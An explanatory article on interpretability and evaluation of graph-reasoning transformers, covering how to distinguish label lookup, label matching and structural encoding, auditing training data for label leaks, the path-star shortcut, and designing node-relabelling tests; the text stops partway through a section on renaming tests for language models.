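# Node labels or graph position: how to tell what a graph-reasoning transformer relies on

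## Three ways a transformer can answer a question about a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. Family trees, road networks and chains of logical deduction are all examples. Researchers who want to know whether a neural network can reason often give it a small graph and ask it to find a path. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, which reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts the next one. Trained transformers often answer such questions correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have learned what particular node names usually mean in its training data, or it may have worked out each node's position from the edges it was given. Both kinds of model can earn the same score on familiar graphs but very different scores on unfamiliar ones.

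### A graph as a sequence of tokens

The example is a small tree with seven nodes and six edges, which all point away from the root: 4>1, 4>6, 1>3, 1>7, 6>2 and 6>5.

```
        4
      /   \
     1     6
    / \   / \
   3   7 2   5
```

The task is to give the path from root 4 to leaf 2, and the answer is 4, 6, 2.

To ask a transformer this question, we first have to turn the drawing into a sequence of tokens. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) list the edges as pairs of tokens, followed by the goal and then the root, and train the model to produce the rest of the path. In that format the example reads `4>1, 4>6, 1>3, 1>7, 6>2, 6>5 | 2 : 4`, and the model should output 6 and then 2. Since the prompt gives both ends of the path, the model only has to work out the middle node, and it will be right half the time if it picks one of the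 root's two children at random.

The format used to describe a graph affects how easily a transformer can work out its structure. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) describes one 15-node tree to the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in several ways, including an edge list ordered from root to leaves, the same list shuffled, and an indented text diagram. The node numbers are random, so they don't reveal the structure. But nodes near the root come early in the ordered list, and the indentation in the diagram shows each node's depth. Some formats lose information. In *Lost in Tokenization*, Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider an input that describes each node only by the probabilities that a random walk from it returns after one step, two steps and so on. They prove that no transformer of any size can always tell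 from this input whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges.

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, which comes from a table with one row per token. The embedding of "6" is the same in every prompt. The layers then add to it. If **x** is the vector at token position *i*, layer ℓ computes

x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where *a* is the output of the attention part of the layer and *m* the output of a small network that works on each token position separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is what people usually mean by a hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe attention as the movement of information: an attention head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. Nothing else in the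 model does this. If the fact that 6 is a child of 4 is to affect what happens at the end of the prompt, attention has to carry it there.

Each layer allows one more round of such movement, so the number of layers limits what a model can work out. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, proved that one layer with a small embedding is enough to check whether an edge exists or to count a node's edges. A single layer would need a width that grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph to find shortest paths or check whether the graph is connected.

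### Labels, depth, distance and role

A node label is the token or name that marks a node. It carries no information about the graph unless labels and graph structure are correlated in the data. Calling the root "4" is arbitrary, but if the data generator happened to give every root a low number, a low number would be evidence that a node is a root.

Graph position is where a node sits in the graph, not where its token sits in the prompt. One kind of graph position is depth, the number of edges from the root to the node. *H-Probes* (2026) counts the root as depth 0 and uses complete binary trees, including ones with this seven-node shape. Node 4 has depth 0, nodes 1 and 6 have depth 1, and the four leaves have depth 2. (Machine learning papers also use "depth" for the number of layers in a model, but here it always refers to the graph.) Distance is the number of edges on the shortest path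 between two nodes. If we ignore arrow direction, node 2 is at distance 1 from node 6 and distance 3 from node 1. A role is a kind of place, such as root, leaf or bridge, that nodes in different graphs can share.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. For graphs, it helps to define a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but stops working when some incidental regularity of that distribution disappears.

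### The same tree, answered three ways

Suppose that in the training data node 6 was nearly always the parent of node 2. A model could then learn, without reading the edges, that when the goal is 2 and the path starts at 4, the next token is 6. Very small transformers are well suited to this strategy, called label lookup. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer with only attention amounts to a set of tables whose entries give how much an earlier token A, combined with the current token B, raises the probability of a next token C. Label lookup on the example tree needs one such entry, with goal 2 as A, root 4 as B and 6 as C.

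Label matching works from the prompt instead. The model looks for the edge that ends in 2, finds 6>2, and takes the label 6. Then it looks for the edge that ends in 6 and finds 4>6. Since 4 is the root, the step after 4 must be 6. It doesn't matter what "6" meant in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the simplest known case, in which attention heads that have seen A followed by B predict B when A appears again. This works for any A and B. Brinkmann and colleagues found heads that apply a similar rule backwards, from the end of an edge to its start, and so move up a tree towards its root.

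With structural encoding, the hidden state for node 6 carries something like "depth 1, one edge from the goal", encoded the same way even if the node were labeled 3 or 900. The model compares the root's children, picks the one nearest the goal and outputs its label. Depth alone would not distinguish node 6 from node 1, because both have the same depth.

Now swap the labels 3 and 6 and leave everything else alone. The edges become 4>1, 4>3, 1>6, 1>7, 3>2 and 3>5.

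```
        4
      /   \
     1     3
    / \   / \
   6   7 2   5
```

The right path is now 4, 3, 2.

| Mechanism | What settles the middle node | Original tree | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label lookup | A learned association between goal 2 and node 6 | 4, 6, 2 | 4, 6, 2 (wrong) |
| Label matching | The edge in the prompt that ends in 2 | 4, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Structural encoding | Which child of the root is one edge from the goal | 4, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |

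After the swap, the lookup answer is no longer a path, because there is no edge from 4 to 6 and 6 has become a leaf. The swap therefore clearly reveals label lookup. It doesn't separate label matching from structural encoding, since both give the right answer before and after the swap. Telling those two apart requires looking inside the model.

A real model can also mix mechanisms. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports two main mechanisms in its models, "token merging" and "structure memorization", and measures how common each becomes as graphs get denser and models get wider.

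### What "identity matching" can mean

People sometimes criticise a model because it "only matches node identities", a phrase that covers two very different things. In label lookup, the model has memorised what goes with the name 6. In label matching, the model treats the 6 in 4>6 and the 6 in 6>2 as the same node because they have the same name.

The criticism applies only to lookup. An edge list can show that two edges meet only by repeating a label, so any correct method has to compare labels somewhere. Breadth-first search uses the structure of the graph, and it does so by comparing labels. It takes a node's label, finds the edges that contain it, and checks the labels at the other ends against the ones it has already visited.

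A model may compute structure without storing depth. In climbing from node 2 to 6 to 4, it takes two steps, which is also the depth of node 2, but no hidden state needs to contain that number. A researcher who looks for depth in the hidden states of such a model might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is guessing from labels. Finding label information can mislead just as easily, because every working model has to output a label at the end and so has label information in its hidden states, even if its structural encoding is perfect.

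### The relabelling symmetry

The swap of 3 and 6 is one instance of a general rule. Let π be any one-to-one renaming of the nodes, G the graph together with the question, and f the function that gives the right answer. Then

f(πG) = πf(G)

In words, renaming the nodes and then answering gives the same result as answering and then renaming. In the example, f(G) is the path 4, 6, 2, and applying the swap gives 4, 3, 2, which is the correct path in the renamed tree. The renaming must also apply to the question, so if the swap had involved node 2, the goal would have changed too. If the answer contains no labels, as with "is there a path from 4 to 2?" or "how many leaves are there?", the right side is f(G), and the answer should not change.

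Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) write the same rule with matrices in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, R a table with a 1 wherever a path joins two nodes, and P the matrix that renames the nodes. If the right answer for A is R, then the right answer for PAPᵀ is PRPᵀ.

This rule describes the task, and a trained model may or may not follow it. Label lookup violates it, while label matching and structural encoding follow it. The rule also doesn't cover the order of the edges in the prompt. A model could treat all names alike and still rely on the root's edges being listed first, and only shuffling the list would reveal this.

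### A node's role and its nearness to other nodes

A node's position can mean either its structural role or the community it belongs to. Srinivasan and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations*, illustrate the difference with a food web in two unconnected parts, a boreal forest and the Antarctic. The lynx and the orca are both top predators and occupy exactly matching places in their separate parts. The coyote is not a top predator, but it belongs to the same tightly knit community as the lynx.

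A structural representation of a node captures its role. Formally, it is a function Γ with Γ(v, G) = Γ(πv, πG) for every renaming π, and it must give the same value to any two isomorphic nodes, meaning nodes that some renaming can exchange while leaving the set of edges as it was. The lynx and the orca therefore get identical representations. A positional embedding, in the familiar sense, gives each node coordinates that reflect closeness, so the lynx lands near the coyote and far from the orca. (Srinivasan and Ribeiro's "positional" is thus narrower than "graph position", which takes in depth and role as well as distance.)

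Nodes 1 and 6 in the example tree are isomorphic because swapping them, along with their children, leaves the tree unchanged. No structural representation of a single node can tell them apart, yet the path to leaf 2 goes through 6 and not 1. Distinguishing them requires information about pairs of nodes, in this case that 6 is one edge from 2 and 1 is three edges from 2. Srinivasan and Ribeiro prove the general result that a question about two nodes needs a joint representation of both. For example, the lynx and the orca have the same individual representation, but the pairs (lynx, coyote) and (orca, coyote) have different joint representations.

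Their experiments show how much this can hurt performance. On PubMed, a network of citations between papers, a graph neural network whose node vectors capture little beyond role scored 0.88 at sorting single papers into classes, where guessing gives 0.33. It scored only 0.51 at predicting whether a link joins two papers, where guessing gives 0.50. Embeddings from a matrix factorisation, which do reflect closeness, scored 0.86 on the classes and 0.87 on the links when averaged over 20 randomised runs.

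Srinivasan and Ribeiro argue that role and closeness are not rival kinds of information. They prove that the fullest joint structural representation contains all the information about a graph that positional embeddings contain. They also ran the factorisation many times on the food web, with the nodes in random order. After about 100 runs, the average vectors for the lynx and the orca were nearly the same, but the average distance from lynx to coyote still differed from the average distance from orca to coyote.

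Tests of a transformer should target the quantity that the question depends on. For a path question, distance from the goal can decide between isomorphic nodes when depth and role cannot. This distance also stays the same when the nodes are relabelled, provided the model measures it from whichever node the prompt names as the goal. A model that encoded "usually close to the node named 2" and carried this from one graph to the next would be using label lookup.

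### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the weights

All of this assumes that each prompt contains its own graph. In another setting, every question is about one fixed graph, whose edges the model memorises during training, and the prompt mentions only a node or two. The label 6 then always refers to the same node, so learned associations with that label are legitimate knowledge of the graph. Relabelling no longer works as a test, because replacing 6 with 3 in the prompt changes which node the question is about.

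Results do not carry over between graphs given in the prompt and graphs stored in the model's weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths in graphs where many equally long branches leave a single root. The models failed even on small graphs when each prompt contained a new one, but succeeded on massive graphs when a single graph was stored in their weights.

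### Failures, search and world models

The mechanism matters in practice because each one fails differently. Label lookup fails when the names change meaning, even on an easy graph. Label matching works with any names, but the number of layers limits how many edges a model can chain. A model that treats all names alike may still rely on a crude feature of the graph's shape.

Ye and colleagues give an example of that last failure. They trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs to predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes. On new graphs of the same kind, the models got almost every graph entirely right. That share fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate fully connected groups of ten. More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not help. According to their theory, two layers are enough for chains of that length,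 so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. They trace it to a rule based on how many edges each node has. The rule works well on typical random graphs, and changing the nodes' names would not have revealed it.

The mechanism a model uses also determines what we can claim about it. Saying that a model searches a graph means that it combines edges from the prompt to reach its answer. It can do this by matching node labels, without encoding depth. Saying that it has a world model is a stronger claim, because it means the model holds some representation of the whole graph and uses it.

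In *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, reads a long random walk over 16 words arranged in a hidden grid. After enough steps, it predicts valid neighbours, and its hidden states come to mirror the grid. Researchers dispute whether the model has inferred the grid or just recalls which words followed the current word earlier, which is label matching. To test this, Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, and moved hidden states from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. Moving the hidden states shifted the model's preference towards the grid, even for grid edges that the ring prompt had never shown.

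They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph work side by side. That may be right, but this result doesn't settle it, because the hidden state came from a run that had read the grid walk and may have included transitions the model had copied into it. A second intervention added one average "grid minus ring" direction to the hidden states. This recovered about 45% of the difference between the two preferences, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels did almost nothing. It was much less effective on edges the prompt had never shown, where copying could not have helped.

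## Checking whether the training data let labels give away the answer

A transformer can learn label lookup from its training data only if labels and answers are correlated there. The first test therefore looks for that correlation in the data, without using the transformer. It takes little work and shows which of the later, more demanding tests can be informative.

### A predictor that sees only labels

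The method comes from work on language benchmarks, where researchers call it a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. A score above chance means that the dataset is at least partly solvable in a way its designers didn't intend.

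For graphs, the predictor should receive the labels in the question but no edges. If the question is "what is the depth of node 6?", it receives only "6". If the question asks for a path, it receives the start and goal and must predict the next node. A table of counts is enough when there are few labels, and a small network works when there are many combinations. Chance accuracy should be defined as the share of the most common answer, since a predictor can reach that score by always giving that answer. All questions about one graph should be in the same set, either training or test, or the predictor may just memorize the graph.

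When only a benchmark's test set is available, one option is cross-validation, which Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide the test set into five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. They applied this to image benchmarks, using a language model that couldn't see the images. On VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, training added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, mostly from what it already knew.

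Labels can also give away the answer when they have real-world meaning. If the nodes are cities and the edges are roads, a pretrained model may already have learned the map during pretraining, so the label-only predictor is worth scoring both before and after training.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Mutual information puts a number on how much a label L reveals about a target such as depth D:

I(L; D) = H(D) − H(D | L)

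H(D) is the entropy of depth, the average uncertainty in bits about a randomly chosen node's depth. H(D | L) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the node's label.

Take a complete binary tree with 15 nodes. It has one node at depth 0, two at depth 1, four at depth 2 and eight at depth 3, so

H(D) = (1/15) log₂ 15 + (2/15) log₂ (15/2) + (4/15) log₂ (15/4) + (8/15) log₂ (15/8) ≈ 1.64 bits

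Suppose the data generator numbers the nodes level by level, so the root is 1, its children are 2 and 3, the next level is 4 to 7, and the leaves are 8 to 15. The label then determines the depth, so H(D | L) is zero and the label carries all 1.64 bits. If the generator instead shuffles the labels for each tree, every label is equally likely to land on every node, and the mutual information is zero. A label-only predictor can then do no better than always guessing depth 3, which is right for 8 of the 15 nodes, or 53%.

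Real leaks are often partial. If the generator shuffles every label except the root's, which is always 1, the label carries about 0.35 bits and the label-only score rises to 60%. Some published data also have fixed labels. In one path-finding dataset in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the start is always node 1 and the goal is always node 2. These fixed labels alone can't reveal which nodes lie on the path between them. But they would invalidate a probe for the start node, which could score perfectly by reading the label 1. The audit therefore has to use the same target as the later test.

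A leak can raise mutual information without raising accuracy. If label 1 landed on the root in 30% of trees instead of the expected 7%, the best guess for that label would still be a leaf, and accuracy would stay at 53%. But mutual information can also suggest a leak where there is none, because estimates from small samples come out too high. Twenty properly shuffled 15-node trees will show roughly 0.1 bits by chance. The remedy is to reshuffle the labels within each tree many times and check whether the original estimate is clearly higher than the reshuffled ones.

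### Edge order and other partial inputs

Random labels don't hide a node's position in the tree if the order of the edges reveals it. Suppose the prompt lists the tree's 14 edges level by level. The first two lead to nodes at depth 1, the next four to depth 2 and the last eight to depth 3. A model can then infer a node's depth from its place in the list, just as it could if the nodes were numbered level by level.

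An auditor can check for this by training the predictor on the place in the list of the edge that leads into each node. Using the place where a node is first mentioned would be misleading, because an inner node below the root appears in three edges and a leaf in only one. Even in a perfectly shuffled list, the inner node's first mention comes at place 3.75 on average and the leaf's at 7.5. A predictor trained on first mentions would therefore beat chance, and the auditor would wrongly attribute this to the edge order instead of the number of edges at each node.

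The number of edges at a node needs its own baseline. In this tree, a node with two edges is the root, a node with one is a leaf, and a node with three is at depth 1 or 2. Guessing depth 2 for every node with three edges gives 13 right answers out of 15, or 87%, without following any path. Edge counts are real information about the graph, but a model that used only them would have learned very little about depth in general. Ye and colleagues' connectivity models went wrong by relying on a rule of this kind.

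Even when a baseline scores at chance, the dataset can still give away the answer. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting a code word in each sentence of a dataset of sentence pairs. Neither word alone revealed the answer, but the two together always did, so any predictor that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could be perfect. Similarly, the start and goal labels in a graph task could each be uninformative but together determine the next node. It is therefore worth testing pairs of inputs as well as single ones, although nobody can test every combination.

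### Small graphs cut from one big graph

A convenient way to produce training data is to build one large graph, label its nodes once, and cut small subgraphs out of it. If nodes 12 and 40 share an edge in one prompt, they will often share one in other prompts, so a model can learn that those two labels are connected. This can happen even though each prompt is different and the test set looks new.

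Dai, Lo and colleagues, in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained models on paths in subgraphs of at most 10 nodes, all cut from the same "backbone" graph. They tracked three scores:

| Score | What the model sees | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The subgraph and the question | Every edge of the predicted path is in the subgraph |
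| Exist accuracy | The subgraph and the question | Every edge is somewhere in the backbone |
| Global accuracy | Only the start and end nodes | The path is correct in the backbone |

Global accuracy is in effect a label-only test of the model itself.

When prompts left out 40% or 60% of the edges in a 10-node backbone, global accuracy reached 100% early in training, while local accuracy rose more slowly. The models memorised the whole backbone first and only later learned to follow the graph in the prompt. Even local accuracy counts some memorised paths as correct, because when a prompt is missing 40% of the edges, both edges of a memorised two-edge path will still be there 36% of the time.

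With a 50-node backbone, global accuracy rose more slowly and local accuracy faster, but exist accuracy stayed above local accuracy. Every edge in a prompt comes from the backbone, so exist accuracy can't be lower than local accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of answers that used at least one real edge missing from the prompt. The prompts in this experiment kept all the edges between the chosen nodes, so these answers must have passed through nodes that weren't in the prompt. The models also produced correct paths of more than 10 edges, after training only on short ones. A path that long can't fit in a 10-node prompt without repeating a node.

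An ordinary test split wouldn't expose this, because the test subgraphs come from the same backbone as the training subgraphs. Renaming the nodes independently in every subgraph removes the problem. If the names have to stay, the test set should come from a different backbone.

### A shortcut that random labels leave in place

So far, the leaks have all been in the prompt. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe one that comes from the answer. In their path-star task, several arms of equal length leave a single start node and never branch. The model gets the edges, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm. Labels and edge order are random in every graph. Here is a small case:

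```
7 > 3 > 8 > 1
7 > 5 > 2 > 6
```

In the format used earlier, the prompt could be `2>6, 7>3, 5>2, 8>1, 7>5, 3>8 | 6 : 7`, and the answer is 5, 2, 6. Working backwards from the goal is easy because only one edge leads into each of 6, 2 and 5. But the model has to write the answer forwards, so it must choose between 3 and 5 first.

Language models normally train by "teacher forcing". At every step the model sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. The training loss for this example is

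−log p(5 | prompt) − log p(2 | prompt, 5) − log p(6 | prompt, 5, 2)

The model can predict 2 by finding the edge that starts at 5, then predict 6 by finding the edge that starts at 2, without using the goal either time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned the cheat, the second and third terms are close to zero, and it learns nothing more from them. It can then learn only from the choice between 3 and 5, which is difficult because the model has to chain several backward steps, and a single wrong step leaves it no better than guessing. If each of *l* steps could be any of |C| operations, there are |C|^*l* combinations to search, with no partial credit. If the model had been forced to predict 2 without seeing 5, it would have needed to learn the first backward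 step from 6, and could have built on that.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on 200,000 training graphs with labels drawn from 100 numbers. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, on arms with four nodes after the start.

| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an arm at random | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Standard | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
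| First node of the answer only | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Earlier answer nodes hidden ("teacherless") | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Answer written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The standard model does no better than picking an arm at random, even though the test graphs have the same shape as the training graphs. To confirm that the model had learned a shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a random neighbour of the start as the first node. On graphs with up to 10 arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used this same task when they saw models fail with new graphs in each prompt.

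Training on the first node alone, without the easy tokens, also fails, so those tokens don't merely distract the model. For the model to learn the task, they must be hard enough that predicting them requires part of the backward search.

None of the audits described so far would catch this. The labels are random, so a label-only predictor scores at chance, and so does a predictor that sees only edge order. Renaming the nodes won't expose it either, because "find the edge that starts at the last node" is a form of label matching. Scoring the first node separately does expose it. In the small example, a model that guesses the arm and then follows edges gets half of the first nodes and all of the others right when it sees the correct earlier nodes. Its per-token accuracy averages 83%, so it could easily be mistaken for a model that has nearly learned the task. Before training, it is worth checking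 for each token of the answer whether a single edge from the previous token determines it.

### What makes the first choice learnable

Of the two remedies in the table, only hiding the earlier nodes tests whether the model can look ahead. Writing the answer backwards turns every step into a lookup, so success shows only that the model can read the graph. With the earlier nodes hidden, GPT-2 Large succeeded on most graphs with short arms, while a smaller transformer trained from scratch succeeded only in the easiest case.

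Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, made a gentler change, in which models are still given the correct earlier nodes but have to predict the next two tokens instead of one. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, this gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while standard training stayed at 50%. They also built a task where the path branches at every step before the goal, which makes the cheat useless. Standard training made progress on this task, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so blocking the cheat is only part of the benefit.

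Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, goes further and argues that the cheat doesn't have to be blocked at all. On this account, the model needs training signal from smaller versions of the same problem, and the original task gives it none. Frydenlund found several changes that made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes at random
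- training the model to rank all the coming nodes in order
- training on trees with side branches, then testing on path-stars
- naming any node on the arm as the target, not just the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two are the best evidence for the argument, because they leave the cheat available. A target one or two edges from the start is easy to find, and learning to find it gives the model a step it can reuse. Nagarajan agrees, in an *FAQ* on the original paper, that mixed lengths should solve the task. The two researchers still disagree about how much the failure matters elsewhere. Frydenlund expects it to be much weaker in complex tasks, which contain smaller subproblems anyway, while Nagarajan replies that standard training may still waste data and computing power even where it eventually succeeds. Frydenlund's remedies refute the claim that standard training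 can't learn the task, but they all stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, so they don't offer a method for large graphs.

Arm length also explains why some results on this task appear to contradict each other. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained a small transformer to predict only the first node. It succeeded when the arms had three nodes after the start but failed at four, the shortest length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiments. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. Models trained on five could then handle up to eight at test time, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never got above chance. Models allowed to write out the backward search solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates. A chance-level score on this task may therefore mean that the model didn't learn the method during training,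 and is weak evidence about whether it could carry the method out.

### Designing the data

Using fresh labels for every graph is the most important choice, because it prevents the model from relying on label lookup. However, it also gives the model far more cases to cover. For graphs with two arms and nine nodes in total, Frydenlund's formula gives about 726,000 possible path-star problems if there are only nine labels to choose from, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ if there are 100. A fixed set of 200,000 graphs is a tiny sample of the larger number, and a model may memorise it instead of learning a method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses such a fixed set. Two rival methods had weaker scores there, which the paper attributes to their developers having generated new graphs for every batch in their own experiments. Using fewer labels makes learning easier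 but weakens the test. With nine labels and the 100 million training samples that Frydenlund used, each problem would appear more than a hundred times on average, in varying edge orders, and few test problems would be new.

Shuffling the edges also creates a less obvious problem. Most language models read from left to right, so information can only move forwards through the prompt, and the model has to join 5>2 and 2>6 differently depending on which comes first. Frydenlund describes why it doesn't help to shuffle whole arms while keeping each arm's edges together. The first node is then always a fixed number of places before the goal, so the model can find it by counting back. Mixing the arms together while keeping each arm's own edges in order avoids this, and models could then learn the task with standard training. Some of the failure on fully shuffled lists therefore comes from reading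 order rather than search, and running both versions shows how much.

Balancing depths stops a model from scoring well by always guessing the most common one. In the 15-node tree, asking about each depth equally often lowers the accuracy of the best blind guess from 53% to 25%. But each tree has only one root, so balancing means either using four nodes from each tree and discarding the other eleven, or weighting each root eight times as heavily as each leaf.

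Training data for path questions needs to balance how far the model has to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found that questions on simple random graphs almost always took only one or two steps of search, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. They then built graphs around a path of chosen length, with every length equally common. A model trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all their test sets.

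The first version of that design introduced a new leak. The start was the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node had exactly one, so a model could have picked out the start by counting incoming edges. Removing the leak required adding a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with varying numbers of edges. Because a change to the generator can introduce a new leak, any change is a reason to rerun the whole audit.

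## Renaming the nodes and seeing whether the answers hold

The relabelling test checks whether a model learned label lookup, whereas an audit of the data shows only whether it could have. The tester renames a graph's nodes consistently, asks the question again, and checks whether the answer changes only by the same renaming. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial language models. But "renaming" can mean several changes to the prompt, and published tests often make two of them at once.

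### Changing one thing at a time

The tester first has to decide which tokens to rename. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) divides a vocabulary into interchangeable tokens and tokens with a fixed meaning, and a valid renaming permutes only the interchangeable ones. In the prompt `4>1, 4>6, 1>3, 1>7, 6>2, 6>5 | 2 : 4`, the numbers are interchangeable and the punctuation has a fixed meaning.

The task also has to treat the labels as arbitrary, and some graph tasks don't. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, GRIT, whose breadth-first search questions require the model to visit a node's neighbours in label order. Renaming the nodes can change the correct order, so a perfect model could fail a relabelling test whose answer key is just the old answer with the new names swapped in.

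There are four useful variants of the test.

| Change to the prompt | What stays the same | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Permute familiar labels | The set of labels, the graph, each edge's place in the list | Learned associations with particular labels |
| Substitute labels never used in training | The graph, each edge's place in the list | Label lookup, or trouble reading or writing the new labels |
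| Reorder the edges | The labels, the graph | Reliance on the order of the list |
| Set a label's usual meaning against the graph | The set of labels, the format | Label lookup, if the wrong answers are the ones the labels predict |

When the prompt lists edges in sorted order, changing only the labels is difficult because renaming can also disrupt that order. The example's sorted edges are 1>3, 1>7, 4>1, 4>6, 6>2, 6>5. Swapping 3 and 6 in place gives 1>6, 1>7, 4>1, 4>3, 3>2, 3>5, which is no longer sorted and is therefore an unfamiliar format for a model trained on sorted lists. Sorting again restores the format but moves the edge into goal 2 from fifth place to third. It is best to rename in place if the training lists were shuffled, and to sort again and average the results over many renamings if they were sorted.

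Conflict cases have to be designed deliberately, because a random permutation produces few of them. Suppose again that in training node 6 was nearly always the parent of node 2. Swapping 1 and 6 gives the edges 4>6, 4>1, 6>3, 6>7, 1>2 and 1>5. The right path is now 4, 1, 2, but 6 is still a child of the root, so a model can't rule it out by checking that the edge from 4 exists. The tester then builds the same tree with 6 replaced by a label that has no association with 2. If the model picks the wrong child 20% of the time in this second tree and 70% of the time when that child is 6, the label accounts for the extra 50 points. With a pretrained model, real names can provide the conflict, for example a road map on which the only road out of Paris leads to Tokyo.

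### Accuracy and agreement

Let M be the model, f(G) the right answer for graph G, and π₁ to π_k the renamings. For each copy, the tester translates the model's answer back into the original labels:

uᵢ = πᵢ⁻¹(M(πᵢG))

Accuracy after relabelling is the share of copies for which uᵢ = f(G). Agreement is the share of pairs of copies for which uᵢ = uⱼ, whether or not the answer is right. Both are then averaged over graphs.

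Accuracy and agreement can differ a lot. Suppose a model is tested on ten graphs, each in two versions with different node names, and gets 80% right on both versions. If it fails on graphs 1 and 2 in the first version and on graphs 3 and 4 in the second, its answers agree on only six of the ten graphs. In general, if the accuracies on the two versions are a and b, the fraction of graphs on which the answers agree is at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b|. With 80% accuracy on both, agreement can range from 60% to 100%, so renaming can change up to 40% of the answers without changing accuracy.

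High agreement doesn't mean much by itself either, since a model that answers "yes" to every question agrees with itself perfectly. Agreement can also fall without any mistakes, such as when a graph has two shortest paths and the model picks the one with lower labels, so it is best to measure agreement on questions with a single right answer. If the model samples its answers at random, the tester should also run each unchanged prompt several times, since renamed copies can't be expected to agree more often than identical ones.

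Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, define a related measure called alpha-covariance. They translate the answers back, count the distinct ones, and compute

1 − (number of distinct answers − 1) / (number of copies − 1)

Alpha-covariance is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if all differ, but it ignores how often each answer occurs. If nine copies out of ten give one answer and the tenth gives another, alpha-covariance is 0.89 and pairwise agreement is 80%. If the copies split five and five, alpha-covariance is still 0.89, but pairwise agreement is only 44%. Alpha-covariance is a poor choice for yes-or-no questions, where ten copies can never score below 0.89.

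Işık and colleagues used it on small transformers that solve formulas in temporal logic, where the names of the propositions are as arbitrary as node labels. They also made a biased version of the training data, in which the names always first appeared in the answer in the same order.

| Training data | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, five propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% | 91.8% |
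| Biased name order | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| Biased name order, with random renaming during training | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The first and third models are almost equally accurate, but the third is much more consistent. Some of the first model's inconsistency is harmless, because many answers can satisfy one formula. While 98.2% of its answers were valid, only 83.2% matched the reference answer. The second row shows how much damage a regularity in the names can do, and the third row shows that random renaming during training repairs it.

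### Renaming tests on language models

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful published design. They randomly relabelled each graph ten times, re-sorted the edges after each relabelling, and tested edge order separately. They turned off random sampling so that identical prompts gave identical answers. The test covered 49 tasks from the Erdős benchmark, with 100 graphs each, and three model families: Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and G1, which is Qwen with further training on Erdős problems.

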